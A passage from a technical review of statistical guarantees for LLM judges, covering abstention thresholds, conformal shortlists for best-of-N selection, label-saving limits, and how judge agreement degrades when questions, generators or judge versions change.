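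In the experiments, where confidence was informative and each calibration set had 1,000 pairs, the average error rate did stay below the limit. With α = 10%, it was between 9.7% and 9.9% for every judge and dataset. An average that close to the limit suggests that many individual splits went over it. The acceptance rates were:

| Judge | MT-Bench | Chatbot Arena | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.6% | 43.0% | 59.4% |
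| Qwen2.5-32B | 50.2% | 55.1% | 98.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.3% | 58.3% | 93.5% |

These figures leave out pairs that people called ties, which makes the task easier. Judges accept far fewer pairs under a stricter limit. With α = 5%, Llama accepted 7.2% of the MT-Bench pairs and the smallest Qwen model accepted 1.8%.

### Training a better confidence score

A team with more labels can train the confidence score. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) does this with a small neural network. Its inputs are the judge's probabilities for one of the answers under many different sets of annotator examples. Five annotators with five examples each give 155 such sets under the paper's definition, so the score could take a lot of compute.

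The network learns from pairs of cases, one where the judge agreed with the human and one where it didn't. Training penalises the network unless it scores the first case higher by at least a margin γ. Jin and colleagues prove that the share of new pairs the network orders wrongly is at most the share of training pairs that miss the margin, plus a term that shrinks as γ and the number of training pairs grow. A wider margin reduces that term but is harder to meet, so training also adjusts γ.

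After training on about 3,000 extra examples per dataset, the score had a 70% chance of ranking a case where Llama 3 70B agreed with humans on AlpacaEval above one where it disagreed, compared with 62% for simulated annotators. Jin and colleagues then used both scores in Jung and colleagues' cascade, with newer open models, a target of 85% agreement and δ = 10%. HH-RLHF is a dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness.

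| Dataset | Simulated annotators: acceptance | Splits that met the target | Learned score: acceptance | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 34.1% | 90.8% | 38.4% | 94.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 51.8% | 90.2% | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| TL;DR | 45.8% | 73.6% | 47.6% | 79.2% |
| HH-RLHF | 31.0% | 46.9% | 36.9% | 51.6% |

The learned score did better on both measures on every dataset, but on the last two, neither score came near the promised 90%. Jin and colleagues attribute this to confidence scores that don't rise steadily with human agreement, and they show real examples of such scores.

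That explanation can't be complete. The guarantee from fixed-order testing doesn't depend on agreement rising with confidence. If agreement rises unevenly, the procedure can stop too early and accept fewer cases, but the chance of choosing a bad threshold still can't exceed δ. Noise in the test samples will push some splits below the target, but not nearly all of them. Yet when the cascade used the models' own probabilities on HH-RLHF, it accepted 59% of cases and met the target in none of the 1,000 splits. This should be practically impossible if the calibration and test cases come from random splits and the bound is computed as described. Something else probably went wrong in these runs, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to identify it.

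### Factual questions: search before abstaining

A judge may be unsure because people's tastes differ, or because it lacks a fact, which it can look up. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies the binomial bound to judges that mark answers to factual questions as right or wrong without a reference answer. The judge first marks the answer from memory. If its uncertainty is above one threshold, the system searches the web and the judge tries again with the top three results. If its uncertainty is then above a second threshold, it abstains.

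For any pair of thresholds fixed in advance, the accepted errors still follow a binomial distribution, so the bound applies unchanged. But the method searches a grid for the pair that accepts as many cases as possible. With 1,000 calibration questions, the grid can contain a million pairs. The theorem doesn't cover a pair chosen this way, as Badshah and colleagues acknowledge, and they also report a version with a Bonferroni correction. The table gives acceptance rates on four sets of questions for the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, judging its own answers with an error limit of 20%.

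| Questions | Memory only | With search | With search, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 93% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 30% |
| Natural Questions | 7% | 82% | 5% |

With a limit of 10%, the corrected version accepted 1% of cases on TriviaQA and none on the other three datasets. The researchers consider the correction far too cautious because neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same cases, and because the uncorrected version kept its average error below the limit in their tests. However, the results in the middle column have not been proven to hold in general. Testing a list of threshold pairs in an order fixed beforehand would avoid the need for the correction, by the same argument as for a single threshold.

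Search also accounts for less of the increase than the second column suggests. When the researchers ran the second prompt with the space for search results left empty, acceptance on HotpotQA still rose from 5% to 57%. Including the search results added another 17 points, bringing it to 74%. Perhaps the empty space made the judge more willing to mark answers as wrong, and many of them were wrong.

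The bound here certifies agreement with another model, Qwen2.5-7B, which labeled each answer correct or incorrect by comparing it with a reference. With a 14-billion-parameter judge and a 15% limit on Natural Questions, acceptance was 56% with these labels but zero when an answer had to match the reference exactly to count as correct.

### What abstention costs

None of these methods makes a poor judge better. On MT-Bench, Llama 3.1 70B agreed with people on 77% of all pairs and on 90% of those it accepted under SCOPE, which implies about 61% agreement on those it declined. Qwen2.5-7B declined three quarters of the pairs, although about 68% of its verdicts on them would have been right. The method discards these correct verdicts because the confidence score can't separate them from the wrong ones. Under the binomial method, a judge that guesses at random will nearly always abstain on every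 pair.

People have to judge the pairs that the LLM judge declines. At the 55.7% acceptance rate on summaries, a team with a million pairs to compare would still have 443,000 to judge by hand, which is hardly more practical than judging the full million. Dropping those pairs is cheaper but changes what the results mean, because a comparison of two chatbots would then rest on the pairs where the judge was confident and leave out many of the close calls.

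The declined pairs are also harder for people. Jung and colleagues collected three to five votes on each of 600 Chatbot Arena pairs. On average, 90% of voters sided with the majority on pairs the cascade accepted and 82% on pairs it declined. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how similar the answers were in length or wording, so its abstentions seem to reflect real disagreement among people. One person's vote may therefore not be enough to settle a declined pair.

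A guarantee that covers only accepted pairs is of limited use for best-of-N selection. If a judge accepts 55.7% of pairs with at most 10% disagreement and a coin flip decides the rest, the overall pairwise error could reach 28%. The win-rate guarantee for best-of-N always requires an error of at most 8.3%. Li and colleagues therefore calibrate the choice among several candidates directly.

With the four heating emails, the judge disagrees with the tenant only on A against B. If it abstained on that pair, it would agree with the tenant on every pair it decided, but the tenant still wouldn't know whether to send A or B.

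## Guaranteeing the choice of one answer among many

The simplest way to extend the abstaining judge from two drafts to ten is to treat the ten as one question with ten possible answers. The judge gives each draft a probability of being the tenant's favourite, picks the draft with the highest probability, and abstains if that probability is below a threshold set on human-labelled cases. Li and colleagues tested this direct extension of Jung and colleagues' method and found that the judge's confidence predicted agreement much less well as the number of candidates grew.

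### Why confidence means less with more candidates

The judge's choice has a probability of at least 50% when there are two drafts, but it can be as low as 5% when there are 20, because the probabilities must add up to 100%. A team could lower its threshold to match, but with more than two drafts the highest probability doesn't show how close the runner-up is. Suppose the judge gives the top two drafts of one email 40% and 38%. For another email, it gives one of ten drafts 35% and each of the others at most 8%. The pick at 35% is probably safer, but a threshold of 38% would reject it and accept the pick at 40%.

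The favourite also has more rivals when there are more drafts. In a simulation by Li and colleagues, every other draft has a 20% chance of being competitive with the favourite, so it has an average of 0.2 rivals with two drafts and 3.8 with 20.

To measure the problem on real data, the researchers set 20 evenly spaced confidence thresholds and computed the agreement rate among the cases above each one. Their "ranking loss" is the share of pairs of thresholds for which the stricter one gives lower agreement. It is 0 if agreement never falls as the threshold rises, and about 0.5 if the two are unrelated. These are the results for Qwen2.5-72B on TL;DR, the dataset of summaries:

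| What the judge has to do | 5 candidates | 10 candidates | 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the favourite directly | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Put the favourite on a shortlist | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Pick the favourite from the shortlist | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

For the small model Llama 3 8B on Chatbot Arena, the loss for direct picks reached 0.46 with 20 candidates, so a stricter threshold hardly helped. But the measure ignores the size of each reversal, and the strictest thresholds may leave few cases, so some of the loss could be noise. The last row also uses a different confidence score and leaves out cases where the favourite wasn't on the shortlist, so it isn't directly comparable with the first.

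Ratings show a similar pattern, because they too have more than two possible answers. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) reports that a confidence threshold of 0.95 kept 38% of a judge's pairwise verdicts, and those it kept were 87% accurate. The same threshold kept only 1.7% of the judge's ratings, and those were 69% accurate.

### A shortlist that contains the favourite

In Li and colleagues' method, Localize-Then-Decide, the judge first uses conformal prediction to narrow the candidates to a shortlist, then picks one answer from it or abstains. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that turn a model's scores into sets of answers with a guaranteed chance of including the right one.

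The calibration set determines the length of the shortlist. For each labelled case, the method records the judge's rank for the human favourite, which is the number of candidates, including the favourite, that the judge scored at least as high as the favourite. With n cases and a tolerance α, the method sorts these ranks from smallest to largest and sets the shortlist length k to the rank in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

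Suppose the tenant has chosen a favourite among eight drafts for each of ten emails. Sorted from best to worst, the judge's ranks for those favourites are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 5.

| Tolerance α | Position in the list | Shortlist length k | Guaranteed chance of including the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8th | 2 | 8/11, or 73% |
| 20% | 9th | 3 | 9/11, or 82% |
| 10% | 10th | 5 | 10/11, or 91% |
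| 5% | 11th, which doesn't exist | All 8 | 100% |

If the ten old cases and the new one are exchangeable, the new favourite's rank is equally likely to fall in any of the 11 places when all the ranks are sorted. It therefore has at least a 10/11 chance of being no larger than the largest old rank. Ties can only raise this chance.

This guarantee is distribution-free, so it holds for any kind of prompt and any judge. It assumes only exchangeability and a single favourite for each prompt. With a poor judge, the shortlist is just longer. If a judge ranked ten drafts at random, the shortlist would need about nine of them to include the favourite 90% of the time.

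A valid set can therefore be too wide to be useful. Gupta and Kumar applied conformal prediction to ratings from 1 to 5. When Llama 3.1 70B rated the coherence of summaries, its sets contained an average of three of the five possible scores at α = 10% and 4.3 at α = 5%.

### Picking from the shortlist or abstaining

The judge picks the shortlisted draft with the highest score, and its confidence is the margin, the gap between that score and the runner-up's. Before computing the margin, the default version rescales the judge's probabilities so that the shortlisted drafts add up to 100%. An invented example with ten drafts and a shortlist of three shows the effect:

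| | Shortlisted drafts | Other seven drafts together | Margin before rescaling | Margin after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email 1 | 30%, 15%, 10% | 45% | 15 points | 27 points |
| Email 2 | 40%, 25%, 25% | 10% | 15 points | 17 points |

Rescaling separates two cases that looked the same. The full score also depends on how many simulated annotators rank a draft first and how much their probabilities vary.

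The margin threshold comes from the binomial bound and fixed-order testing that Jung and colleagues use for pairs, but the calibration counts only cases whose favourite is on the shortlist. On those cases, the test limits the share of wrong picks to ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ over calibration sets. For the cases that the system accepts,

P(pick is the favourite) = P(favourite is on the shortlist) × P(pick is the favourite, given that it is on the shortlist)

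≥ (1 − α)(1 − ε)

With both tolerances at 10%, the chosen answer should be people's favourite in at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of accepted cases. Guaranteeing 90% would require tolerances of about 5% each.

### Where the combined guarantee needs more than exchangeability

The shortlist contains the favourite in 90% of all cases, but the formula requires it to do so in 90% of accepted cases. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that the rate can be far lower among cases that aren't selected at random. Suppose the shortlist omits the favourite in 100 of 1,000 cases and the system accepts 500 cases. If 80 of those omissions are among the accepted cases, the miss rate there is 16%, and the combined guarantee falls from 81% to 0.84 × 0.9 ≈ 76%.

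Li and colleagues therefore assume that misses become rarer as the margin threshold rises. This is an observed pattern, not a theorem. With Qwen2.5-72B and ten summaries, the favourite missed the shortlist in 8.4% of all cases, 2.9% of those with a margin of at least 0.4, and 0.5% of those with a margin of at least 0.8. The rate fell steadily in all six combinations of judge and dataset that they report. The proof requires only the weaker assumption that misses are no more common among accepted cases than overall.

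The proof has another gap. The conformal guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, but the combined guarantee is supposed to hold for at least a share 1 − δ of individual sets. Suppose shortlists of three include the favourite 89% of the time, just short of the 90% required when α = 10%. With 100 calibration cases, the rule will still choose a length of three or fewer for about a third of calibration sets. The shortfall shrinks as the calibration set grows, so it would be small with the roughly 1,500 cases in each of Li and colleagues' calibration sets.

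A team could avoid both problems by using some of its labels to fix the shortlist length and the rest to count every wrong accepted pick, including those where the favourite missed the shortlist. The binomial bound would then cover the whole error, with a limit of 19%, regardless of how misses are distributed. In the best case, with no errors and δ = 10%, certifying this limit takes 11 accepted cases, compared with 22 for ε = 10%. Another option is the method in *Confidence on the Focal* (2024), which builds conformal sets whose guarantee holds for the selected cases.

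### How well it worked

Li and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, randomly splitting each into calibration and test halves 1,000 times. The table shows results for ten summaries, a target of 81% and δ = 10%. Both methods use the same type of score, so the shortlist is supposed to be the only difference.

| Judge | Agreement without abstention | Direct method: acceptance | Splits that met the target | With shortlist: acceptance | Splits that met the target |
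|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 35% | 63.1% | 45% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 52% | 50% | 72.6% | 64% | 95.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% | 56% | 76.4% | 70% | 96.8% |

With Qwen2.5-72B, the direct method's success rate fell from 82% with five summaries to 50% with 20, while the shortlist version stayed at 91% or above. A cascade of Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-OSS-120B accepted 81% of cases and met the target in 94.2% of splits.

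These figures are hard to accept as they stand. Li and colleagues blame the direct method's failures on the broken link between confidence and agreement. That can't fully explain the failures, just as it couldn't for Jin and colleagues' results for pairs, because fixed-order testing stays valid without such a link. *Learn then Test* (2021) uses a nearly steady relationship only as a reason to start testing at the strictest thresholds. Jin also co-wrote the Localize-Then-Decide paper.

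The reported gains are also inconsistent with the method's description. In one version, the judge's plain average probability determines both the shortlist and the margin. The two highest-scoring drafts are then on any shortlist of two or more, so the pick and its margin are exactly the same as in the direct method. Only the threshold can differ, and a looser threshold accepts every case that the stricter one does, plus some others. With GPT-OSS-120B on summaries, this version raised acceptance from 52% to 63% and agreement on accepted cases from 83% to 87%. For both to be true, the agreement rate on the additional cases would have to be

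(0.63 × 0.87 − 0.52 × 0.83) / (0.63 − 0.52) = 106%

The result exceeds 100% for all 12 combinations of judge and dataset in the main comparison, so rounding probably doesn't explain this. The mathematics doesn't depend on these experiments, but the shortlist's practical advantage is unproven until someone reproduces them.

### Nobody chose a favourite from 20

The four datasets contain human choices between two answers. To build larger sets, Li and colleagues grouped the comparisons by prompt and kept the 3,000 prompts with the most different answers. The favourite was the answer people preferred most often. Each test case combined the favourite with 4, 9 or 19 other answers to the same prompt, drawn at random.

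When a prompt had too few answers, the researchers had other language models write more. They gave these models a losing answer as a guide to style, so that the new answers would not be better than the favourite, but they don't report having people check this. If a prompt had only one recorded comparison, 18 of its 20 candidates would be written by these models, and nobody would have compared those 18 with the favourite.

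These labels could therefore make a judge look worse or better than it is. If a machine-written answer is better than the supposed favourite, a judge that picks it is wrongly marked as mistaken. If most of the added answers are clearly worse, the task is easier than choosing among 20 good drafts from one model. A guarantee calibrated on these labels covers only agreement with them, so a team that wants to guarantee that its judge picks people's favourite of ten answers would need people to read all ten.

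### Showing the shortlist to a person

A system can also stop after the first step and show the shortlist to the user. This guarantee is weaker, but it is distribution-free and covers every prompt. The tenant would read perhaps three drafts instead of ten, with a 90% chance that those three include the favourite.

How much such a list helps depends on who chooses from it. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) compares two extremes, an expert who always recognises the right answer if it is on the list and a guesser who picks from the list at random. If the list has three drafts and a 90% chance of including the right one, the expert succeeds 90% of the time and the guesser 30%. The tenant is close to the expert, since the tenant's own preference defines the right answer. A colleague guessing what the tenant would like is somewhere between the expert and the guesser.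 *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way for people in that position to use such a list is not well defined.

Li and colleagues' shortlist has the same length for every prompt, which may not be ideal. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024, *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*) gave people lists of possible answers in a preregistered randomised trial. Participants were more accurate with conformal sets, which grow when the model is unsure, than with fixed-length lists that had the same guarantee.

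The 90% guarantee for the shortlist does not carry over if the shortlist is shown only when the judge abstains. Suppose the shortlist omits the favourite in 10% of all cases, but in only 5% of the 70% that the judge accepts. It then omits the favourite in about 22% of the cases left for a person. The lower miss rate among accepted cases supports the combined guarantee, but it also means a higher miss rate in the cases where the user would see the shortlist.

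### A near-best answer

Under a guarantee that the judge picks the favourite, a close second counts as a complete failure. In the heating example, picking B counts as wrong even though the tenant scores it only 0.10 below A. The problem grows with the number of candidates, because more of them are nearly as good as the best.

The calibration method also works with a more lenient definition of success. A team could count a pick as right if its human score is within 0.15 of the best candidate's, which would make B a success. Each case is still either right or wrong, so the binomial bound still applies. The lenient definition also removes the need for a single favourite. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes a general procedure for limiting losses other than a simple error rate, such as the average loss in quality.

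The drawback is that people would have to score every candidate on a common scale, which Landesberg's recovery measure also requires. It would take less work for them to mark every draft they would be equally happy to send, and choosing any of those drafts would count as a success.

### An acceptable answer, or none

Even a perfect choice can be a bad email if all the drafts are poor. Ordinary preference data can't reveal this, because people only say which of two answers is better. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, add the option of rejecting all the answers. They give rejection a fixed reward of 0, so the probability that a person chooses answer i becomes

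P(i) = exp(rᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(rⱼ))

where the 1 stands for rejection. Under the Bradley–Terry model, rewards of 1 and 0 mean the same as rewards of −1 and −2. Here they don't. With rewards of 1 and 0, a person rejects both answers 21% of the time, and with −1 and −2 the figure is 67%. A reward above 0 means that a person would choose the answer over nothing more often than not.

On hard prompts, adding candidates can make a bad pick more likely to pass this test. Suppose 1% of candidates are acceptable and the judge wrongly gives 2% of the bad ones a positive score. With 32 candidates, there is a 27% chance that at least one is acceptable, but a 47% chance that at least one bad candidate gets a positive score. Rho and Lee prove that false acceptances rise with the number of candidates when acceptable answers are rare enough. In their experiment, false acceptances rose from 104 out of 2,000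 picks with one candidate to 210 out of 2,000 with 32, even though average quality improved.

The proposed remedy is a threshold that rises with the number of candidate answers, N. The method uses the judge's scores on hard prompts to set the threshold so that the best of N answers is no more likely to pass than a single answer was to score above 0. If 5% of single answers score above 0, the threshold for 16 candidates is the score that only about 0.3% of single answers exceed. The system generates 16 answers and stops if the best one passes. Otherwise, it generates 16 more and applies a higher threshold. If none passes, it can decline to answer.

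| | Best of 32 | With rising thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Bad picks accepted | 210 | 63 |
| Good picks accepted | 1,539 | 1,053 |
| Good picks rejected | 74 | 548 |
| Share of accepted picks that were good | 88.0% | 94.3% |

The system thus avoided 147 bad answers but withheld hundreds of good ones. That trade-off may be acceptable for legal advice, but probably not for a thank-you note. The preferences were also simulated. A small model continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier with added random noise replaced human judges.

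The thresholds don't come with a guarantee, but a team could add one by applying the binomial bound to accepted picks in a fresh sample. If 63 of 1,116 picks were bad, the team would have 95% confidence that at most about 7% of accepted picks are bad. Labelling a pick as good or bad takes much less work than labelling the favourite, because a person has to read only the picked answer and decide whether it is good enough to send.

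## What the guarantees assume, and when the assumptions fail

Every certificate described so far uses human labels. Checking that the judge is consistent, that its confidence looks sensible, or that other models agree with it can't replace those labels, because none of these checks can guarantee agreement with people.

### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of emails. In 20 of the pairs, exactly one email quotes tenancy law, and the judge always prefers that one. Now imagine two worlds with the same emails and the same judge outputs:

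| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People's choice on the 20 pairs | The email that quotes the law | The other email |
| People's choice on the other 80 pairs | Same as the judge's | Same as the judge's |
| Agreement rate | 100% | 80% |

A method that uses no labels has the same information in both worlds, so it must give the same result in both. If it certifies 90% agreement, the certificate is false in World 2. Abstaining on those 20 pairs would avoid the error, but the method can't identify them from the data. The same construction works for any other 20 pairs, so only a method that abstains on every pair is safe in all such worlds. Adding judges or repeating the calls doesn't help, because those outputs can also be identical in both worlds.

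Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove a similar result for a judge that moves to a new task. They show that there are two possible new tasks that no procedure can tell apart using labels from the old task and unlabelled cases from the new one. On at least one of the two, any procedure's probabilities are off by an average of at least 25 percentage points.

Language models learn from human writing and agree with people far more often than chance on most tasks. This is a good reason to expect agreement, and it may make World 2 seem contrived. But the evidence for agreement consists of earlier human labels, and the expectation sometimes fails. On flattery, for instance, three judges from different companies agreed closely with each other and much less with people.

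The labels can also be wrong. Badshah and colleagues tested their SCOPE method by randomly flipping some calibration labels while keeping the test labels clean. With Llama 3.1 70B on MT-Bench and a 10% error limit, the acceptance rate fell from 55% to 15% when they flipped 5% of the labels, and to 2% when they flipped 10%. The error rate stayed below the limit. Mistakes that all lean one way are more dangerous than random ones. If the hired labelers like long emails and the tenants don't, the certificate only covers agreement with the labelers.

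### How far a judge can stretch a few labels

If some labels are unavoidable, a judge might at least make each one go further. Prediction-powered inference does this for averages. The judge scores a large set of cases, people label a small random sample, and the sample reveals how far off the judge is:

estimate = judge's average on the large set + average of (human score − judge's score) on the labelled sample

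Suppose the judge picks a chatbot's answer in 70% of 10,000 comparisons. On 200 labelled comparisons, the judge picks it 71% of the time and people pick it 63% of the time. The judge overstates the win rate there by 8 points, so the corrected estimate is 70 − 8 = 62%. This estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is, though a poor judge makes it noisy. A refined version gives the judge's scores less weight when they are less informative. With the best weight, the estimate is never noisier than one from the labels alone.

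Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, work out the most that any such method can save. For yes-or-no scores, a judge multiplies the value of each label by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. They then prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with people at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. In that case, 100 labels with the judge's help are worth at most 200 without it, even if the judge scores a billion cases.

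The reason is that a strong model rarely fails, so the judge's errors are at least as common as the failures it has to count. Suppose people approve of 90% of a model's answers and the judge agrees with them on 90%. If all of the judge's errors are rejections of good answers, ρ² is 0.44 and each label counts as 1.8 labels. If all of them are approvals of bad answers, the agreement rate is still 90%, but the judge approves everything and saves no labels.

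The limit applies only to unbiased methods that label a random sample and treat the judge as a black box. It also loosens when judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many errors as the evaluated model, the factor can reach four. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates into the estimate, and one version lets these rates vary across types of output. This approach could save more labels, but it requires stronger assumptions about the judge.

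Actual savings were mostly smaller than the limit. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, the savings factor exceeded two only when the leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it came close to two for some models but never exceeded it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts increased the savings somewhat. Those judges are old, but the theorem's limit depends on how the judge compares with the model it evaluates, so better judges don't remove the limit when the evaluated models improve as well.

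The limit also applies when a team uses a second judge to help measure the first judge's agreement rate with people. When the choice is between two answers, the second judge is right about whether the first agrees with people if and only if the second agrees with people itself. If the second judge agrees with people no more often than the first, using it saves at most half the human labels.

These methods don't correct individual picks. In the chatbot example, the correction lowers the win rate by eight points but doesn't identify which verdicts were wrong. A team can use the methods to estimate the average human score of the judge's picks, which is enough to decide whether choosing from 16 drafts serves users better than choosing from four.

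### Ninety percent on average

Suppose a judge gives 700 confident verdicts, and people's preferences turn out as follows:

| Questions | Verdicts | People agree | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday chat | 600 | 570 | 95% |
| Medical | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| All | 700 | 630 | 90% |

A certificate of 90% agreement would be true here, but a clinic that used the judge only for medical questions would find the judge wrong four times in ten. The confidence threshold doesn't filter out these errors, because the judge is overconfident about medicine and all 100 medical verdicts cleared the threshold.

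No method can give a useful guarantee for each question separately without assumptions about how preferences vary from question to question. A prompt that turns up once in a million cases has a 99.9% chance of being absent from a calibration set of 1,000 cases. If people prefer answer A to that prompt in one possible world and answer B in another, the calibration set almost always looks the same in both. Any verdict the judge gives is wrong in one of those worlds, so it has to abstain. The same argument applies to every rare prompt, and nearly all real prompts are rare.

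Shortlists have the same problem. Suppose a shortlist must have a 90% chance of including the favourite on each individual prompt, and any of ten drafts could be the favourite. Each draft then needs about a 90% chance of being listed, so the average shortlist contains about nine of the ten drafts.

Guaranteeing agreement within groups partly solves this problem. The team sorts its calibration cases into chat and medical questions and sets a threshold for each group. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), which develops a method for abstaining under changing conditions, mentions such guarantees by their usual name in conformal prediction, Mondrian guarantees. With a separate threshold for medical questions, the judge in the example would probably abstain on most of them, which is what the clinic needs. But each guarantee is still an average over its group, so a judge could do well on colds and badly on drug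 interactions. The team also has to choose the groups in advance and get labels for each one.

Coverage guarantees are hard to achieve with small groups of cases. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned judges' ratings into intervals meant to contain the human rating 90% of the time. They compared seven methods for continuous intervals on four reasoning datasets of about 200 cases each, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Two methods reached 90%, but their intervals were 2.9 to 3.9 points wide on a scale from 1 to 5, so they ruled out very little. The other five fell short on all four datasets, and coverage for one was as low as 69%. A lack of exchangeability can't explain these shortfalls, because the cases were split randomly into calibration and test sets. A likely cause is that the methods fitted and calibrated their intervals on the same hundred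 or so cases.

### When the questions change

If half of the judge's confident verdicts, rather than a seventh, were about medicine, its agreement rate would fall from 90% to 77.5%, even if the judge and people's preferences stayed the same. Kleinkop and colleagues call this loss of agreement judge drift, and it can come entirely from a change in the mix of cases.

Badshah and colleagues measured how much it matters by setting a threshold on one benchmark and using it on another. The table shows how often people disagreed with the verdicts that Qwen2.5-32B accepted under a 10% limit:

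| Calibrated on | Tested on MT-Bench | Tested on RewardBench | Tested on Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 10.0% | 3.5% | 9.0% |
| RewardBench | 19.3% | 9.8% | 20.3% |
| Chatbot Arena | 10.7% | 3.8% | 9.9% |

RewardBench is the easiest of the three benchmarks for this judge. A threshold calibrated there accepts about 98% of the pairs on any of them, so on the harder two the judge hardly ever abstains and its error rate doubles. A threshold calibrated on hard cases is safe to use on easy ones, but it makes the judge abstain unnecessarily. The MT-Bench threshold accepts only 67% of RewardBench pairs, although the judge could have decided nearly all of them within the limit.

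The two chat benchmarks transfer to each other fairly well, which suggests that small changes in the questions have a limited effect. But a team can't count on this, because it may not know whether its new questions are harder until it has labels for them. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) reports a similar failure in a related method that removes doubtful claims from a model's answers. The method's guarantee did not hold when the calibration claims came from a different source than the test claims.

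### When the generator changes

A judge calibrated on one model's emails may be used on a newer model's emails a few months later. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on pairs of answers from older, weaker models and tested them on pairs from newer, stronger ones. Each pair contained a right and a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, both from the same model, which resembles the choice in best-of-N selection. Accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points across all nine combinations of judge and training method.

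Judges seem to lose accuracy on strong models' answers mostly because those answers are unfamiliar, rather than because their mistakes are harder to spot. In eight of nine combinations, judges trained on the strong models' answers did better on those answers than on the weak models' answers. Retraining from scratch on the new answers raised accuracy on them by up to 7.6 points. Continuing to train the old judge on the new answers also helped, and for two of the three judges it worked about as well.

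New questions had a larger effect. Judges were up to 10.2 points less accurate on questions that were not in their training data than on new answers to training questions. All of these judges were small fine-tuned models, and the labels recorded correctness, so the losses may differ for a large general-purpose judge that compares emails.

A new generator also undermines the best-of-N theorems, because pairwise error and squared error are averages over the answers that a particular model writes. A measured pairwise error of 3% depends on both the judge and the generator, so it has to be measured again when either changes.

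### When the judge changes

Companies replace models often, and a team that calls a judge through an online service may have little choice about when. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied three updates of open models that scored research proposals. They asked how much of the top 30% would change if a team kept its prompt and swapped only the model:

| Update | Change in the top 30% | Pairs tied under the new version |
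|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 59% | 86% |

The Mistral update changed the top group almost as much as unrelated new scores would have, which is about 70%. Some of the turnover is noise, since the judges ran at a temperature of 0.6 and would not have repeated their scores exactly even without an update.

The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Its written comments still differed between proposals, and when asked to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones, so it had failed only at turning its comments into a score. A team that read a few of the comments would have noticed nothing wrong. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in scores, and the problem didn't appear when the same model reviewed code.

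Essay marking shows milder versions of the same problem. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared successive versions of models from Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. All five version changes made the judge harsher or more lenient, by up to 133 points on a 0-to-1,000 scale, and four also changed its agreement with human marks. For best-of-N selection, a uniform change in harshness matters only if the system also requires a minimum score, because a different share of answers then passes.

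Both studies recommend keeping a fixed set of test items. *Who Drifted* (2026) explains that because the items and their human labels never change, any change in the scores on them must come from the judge. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five changes. Rescoring essays with known human marks also almost completely removed the false 133-point decline, though it couldn't correct disagreements about particular essays.

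Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls before a new judge goes into use. If the new judge's scores have collapsed onto a few values, they advise against using it. If its ranking of the items differs from the old judge's by more than repeated runs of one version would differ, the team should rescore its old items. If only the general level of the scores has shifted, a simple correction is enough. A judge that abstains needs a new threshold even in that last case, because the old threshold is based on the old judge's confidence.

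### Reweighting old labels and buying new ones

When the mix of questions changes, a team can sometimes reuse its old labels by giving each one a weight:

w(x) = how common case x is now / how common it was in the calibration set

In the example with 700 verdicts, suppose half of the future verdicts will be medical. Each medical label then gets a weight of 0.5/(1/7) = 3.5, and each chat label gets a weight of 0.5/(6/7) = 0.58. The weighted agreement rate is 77.5%, which is the correct figure for the new mix. Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because it reduces the effective number of labels from 700 to 343 by the usual formula, (Σw)²/Σw².

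Afrin and Shihab prove that exact weights recover the average loss on the new cases under two conditions. People must still judge any given case the same way, and every kind of new case must appear in the calibration set. If the new cases include medical questions and the calibration set has none, no weighting can correct for the gap. In practice the weights are unknown and have to be estimated. Afrin and Shihab's method worked in controlled tests, but it failed on real changes of task when they estimated the weights from the words in the questions.

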